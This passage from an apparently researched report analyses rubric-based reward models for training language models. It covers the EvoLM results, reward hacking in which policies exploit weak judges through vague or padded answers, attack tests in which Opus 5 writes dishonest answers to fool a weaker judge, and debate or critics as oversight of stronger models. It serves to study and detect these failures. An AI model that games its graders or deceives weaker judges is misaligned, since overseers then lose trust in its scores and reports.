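| Rubrics by GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 42.0% | 66.7% |
| Rubrics by untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 36.0% | 67.5% |
| Rubrics by *EvoLM* | 46.0% | 43.4% | 69.3% |
| Skywork reward model, no rubric | 86.4% | 79.1% | 59.7% |

*EvoLM*'s headline claim is that its rubrics outperform GPT-4.1's by 25.7% on RewardBench 2, a relative gain equal to 9.4 percentage points. Most RewardBench 2 questions offer four responses, so guessing scores about 25%. On JudgeBench the advantage over GPT-4.1 is only 1.4 points. The Skywork model beat every rubric on both benchmarks but trained the worst policy, so these benchmarks are weak evidence of how useful a rubric's or model's scores are in training.

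The *EvoLM* policy's lead in average score also comes mostly from coding tests. On HumanEval+, a coding test, it scored 86.2% and the policy trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics scored 58.7%. That test accounts for 2.3 of the 2.6 points between their averages. Two coding tests account for the entire lead over the policy trained with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B. HumanEval+ scores were also unstable, ranging from 72% to 86% when only the judge's size changed.

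On AlpacaEval, the one test of open-ended responses, *EvoLM* scored 42.2%, below both GPT-4.1 (45.5%) and untrained Qwen3-8B (45.9%). This is disappointing for a method meant mainly to grade responses that programs can't check. The experiment shows that a model can write useful criteria for itself, but it is weaker evidence that these criteria generally beat a stronger model's.

### From judging to matching

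One problem in *EvoLM* is to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Untrained Qwen3-8B wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the response "correctly calculates the maximum area". The trained author put 80% of the weight on one criterion, which requires an area of 144. The 1.7B judge can then look for that number instead of solving the problem.

Training also made the criteria more specific in other kinds of task. For a writing prompt, the untrained model listed "Keyword Frequency" as a criterion, while the trained model wrote one requiring the word "innovation" at least twice in each paragraph. Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria that were just short labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that named a specific value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

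Training is only part of the explanation. The instructions to the author already recommended a criterion of the form "the answer is equivalent to XXX" with a weight of about 0.8, and by step 100 the rubric for the rectangle contained the value 144. Most of the final criteria still give no specific value, so the judge still has a lot to interpret.

The model also supplies the values stated in the rubric. Suppose Qwen3-8B wrongly calculated the largest area as 128 and put that in the rubric. If the current response gave 128 and an earlier one gave the correct answer, 144, the rubric author would earn a reward for marking down the correct answer. *EvoLM* also tried separate models for the two roles, which raised RewardBench 2 accuracy from 46.0% to 48.4% but left the policy's average at 69.3%. Both models started as Qwen3-8B, so they would still tend to make the same errors.

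### Are later responses really better?

*EvoLM* doesn't report how often the later response in a pair was better, and other experiments show that it can be worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. If *EvoLM*'s policy had followed that course, many pairs from after the peak would have been labelled the wrong way round, and the author would have been rewarded for criteria that favoured the worse responses.

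Two results suggest that this did not ruin *EvoLM*. First, the final policy did well on maths and coding tests with checkable answers. Second, the method worked nearly as well with two kinds of response pairs that didn't depend on time. In one, the worse response answered a question that the model had guessed from the better response. In the other, the model saw the rubric only when it wrote the better response. Both resulting policies averaged 68.6%, 0.7 points below the main one.

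Part of the data would be easy to check directly. The training prompts include maths and code, so researchers could count how often the later response was right and the earlier one wrong, and how often the reverse was true. For open-ended prompts, they would need human graders.

### When the graded model is strongest

There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trains a policy on rubric scores when the policy is clearly stronger than both the rubric author and the judge. The nearest evidence comes from work that either studies evaluation or doesn't use rubrics.

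In attack tests by Qin and colleagues, a strong model had more to exploit when a weak model wrote the rubrics. Opus 5 wrote dishonest answers, and the weaker Haiku 4.5 judged them. The attack succeeded on 18% of the 150 tasks when Haiku 4.5 also wrote the rubrics, compared with 8% when Opus 5 wrote them. On the 45 hard tasks, the figures were 98% and 36%, but these exaggerate the problem because the researchers chose tasks on which rubrics by at least two of three reference authors had already failed.

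Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies on school maths problems with judges that were given neither a rubric nor the correct answer. One judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the 1.5B policy it graded. Over 150 steps, the policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 46.5%, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 55% to 99%. But the judge could solve the problems about as well as the policy, so it was smaller but not clearly weaker. According to Wang, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a judge weaker than the policy and found that the exploitation happened faster when the judge was weaker still.

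A weak model might also help without giving a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answers. One copy of the strong model sees the comments, and a second copy learns to imitate the first without seeing them. The weak model only has to give useful hints, which is easier than writing a complete standard for work it couldn't produce.

### A strong author and a trusted author

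An author is strong if it can write good criteria, and trusted if people have good reason to believe it did, for example because they checked the criteria against a reliable source. GPT-5.6 Sol was a trusted author in Lin's exam study because most of its rubrics contained official answers, so a weaker model that copied those answers accurately would have deserved the same trust. Opus 5 was the strongest author in the attack tests, but its rubrics still rewarded many dishonest answers.

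The same tests suggest that a weak judge with the right rubric can resist attacks from a stronger model. The attack never succeeded against the rubrics built from the list of supported claims, even with Haiku as judge and Opus as attacker, although that comparison was partly circular.

If a strong but untrusted model wrote the criteria, a weak and trusted judge can vouch only for the match between the response and the text of the rubric, and only up to its own error rate. What else it can detect depends on the fault, as some versions of the bicarbonate rubric show:

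| Fault in the rubric | Can the judge detect it? |
|---|---|
| Requires 300 mEq when the reference answer gives 150 | Yes, if it can see the reference |
| Requires 300 mEq, and there is no reference | Only if it knows the right dose |
| Has no criterion about the dose | Only if it realises that the dose matters |
| Rewards a stock phrase that the graded model always uses | Perhaps, by comparing responses with and without the phrase |

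Omissions from a rubric are especially hard to detect because there is no statement to check. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether a response names the right capital, so a response can add a false claim and still get full marks.

Human judges can also be misled by an adviser who knows more than they do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a judge relies on a single, more knowledgeable adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were people, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. A rubric author could also obscure evidence by leaving out a criterion, deliberately or not.

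Nagl recommends that an expert review any rubric drafted by a model, and that the judge and rubric together pass a test on answers with known outcomes before they grade real ones. Reviewers can do this without being better than the author at everything, but they need some answers whose quality they are sure of. Such answers become scarce when the graded model is the best available.

Another option is to have a second strong model look for faults. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on answers to coding and logic problems. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. With a critic, the judge's macro-F1 rose by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and did not change significantly in the other two.

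The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges checked much less when there was a critic. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no difference. Nobody seems to have tested whether a critic can expose a bad criterion in the same way. A critic can prove a program wrong by giving an input that makes it fail, but there is no equivalent proof that a medical rubric is missing a criterion.

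### What changes when a policy trains against the scores

Training makes a judge's mistakes more serious, because each mistake in a response's favour makes similar responses more likely. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes how this happens when a judge gives credit for vague statements. Suppose one response recommends 150 mEq over four hours, and another recommends "a suitably cautious dose". If the judge passes both on the dose criterion and the vague response meets one more minor criterion than the specific one, the vague response gets the higher score, and over many such prompts the policy learns to be vague.

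Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and had three frontier models from different companies check them:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three models reject / weight of all new credits

| Judge during training | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
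| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the apparent progress was false, and an ordinary accuracy test had given little sign of this. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and had wrongly credited only 10%. The accuracy test and the measure of false progress have different denominators, but a developer who saw only the accuracy results might have considered the judge good enough.

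Criteria with several requirements accounted for 36% of the false credits, because the judge accepted responses that met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it. The rest were imprecise matches, such as a response on the right topic that never made the required claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in similar proportions. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help both weak and strong judges.

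These results suggest that the judge's accuracy matters more than how much stronger the policy is than the judge. Policies with 14B and 32B parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the 7B one did. Wang also found that policies exploited more accurate judges less (rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of policy and judge). But Wang had too little data to separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the gap in ability, and neither study included a policy far stronger than its judge.

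A better judge can't repair an incomplete rubric. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, frontier judges using the medical rubrics preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight was on things a response should contain and less than 9% was on errors or things to avoid. The policy learned to include more, and its responses became longer and made more false claims.

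Changing the scoring rule can reduce this damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they combined into a score. The trained policy's answers became more appropriate when responses had to meet whole groups of criteria, and also when the judge rated each response against the list as a whole. Shorter responses, different weights and a penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent the decline.

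Developers who want to detect exploitation usually need a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger model from another family and looks for a growing gap. A constant bias in either judge doesn't affect this test, because it doesn't change how much the gap grows. But when the graded model is the strongest available, there is no stronger judge to compare with.

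Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this problem. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and they calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same words without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. It closely tracked the frontier judges' scores in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak judge it stopped shrinking at about the point where real progress stopped. A weak overseer could use it to decide when to end training, but not to detect a wrong dose in the rubric, because a policy can learn a wrong standard just as thoroughly as a right one.
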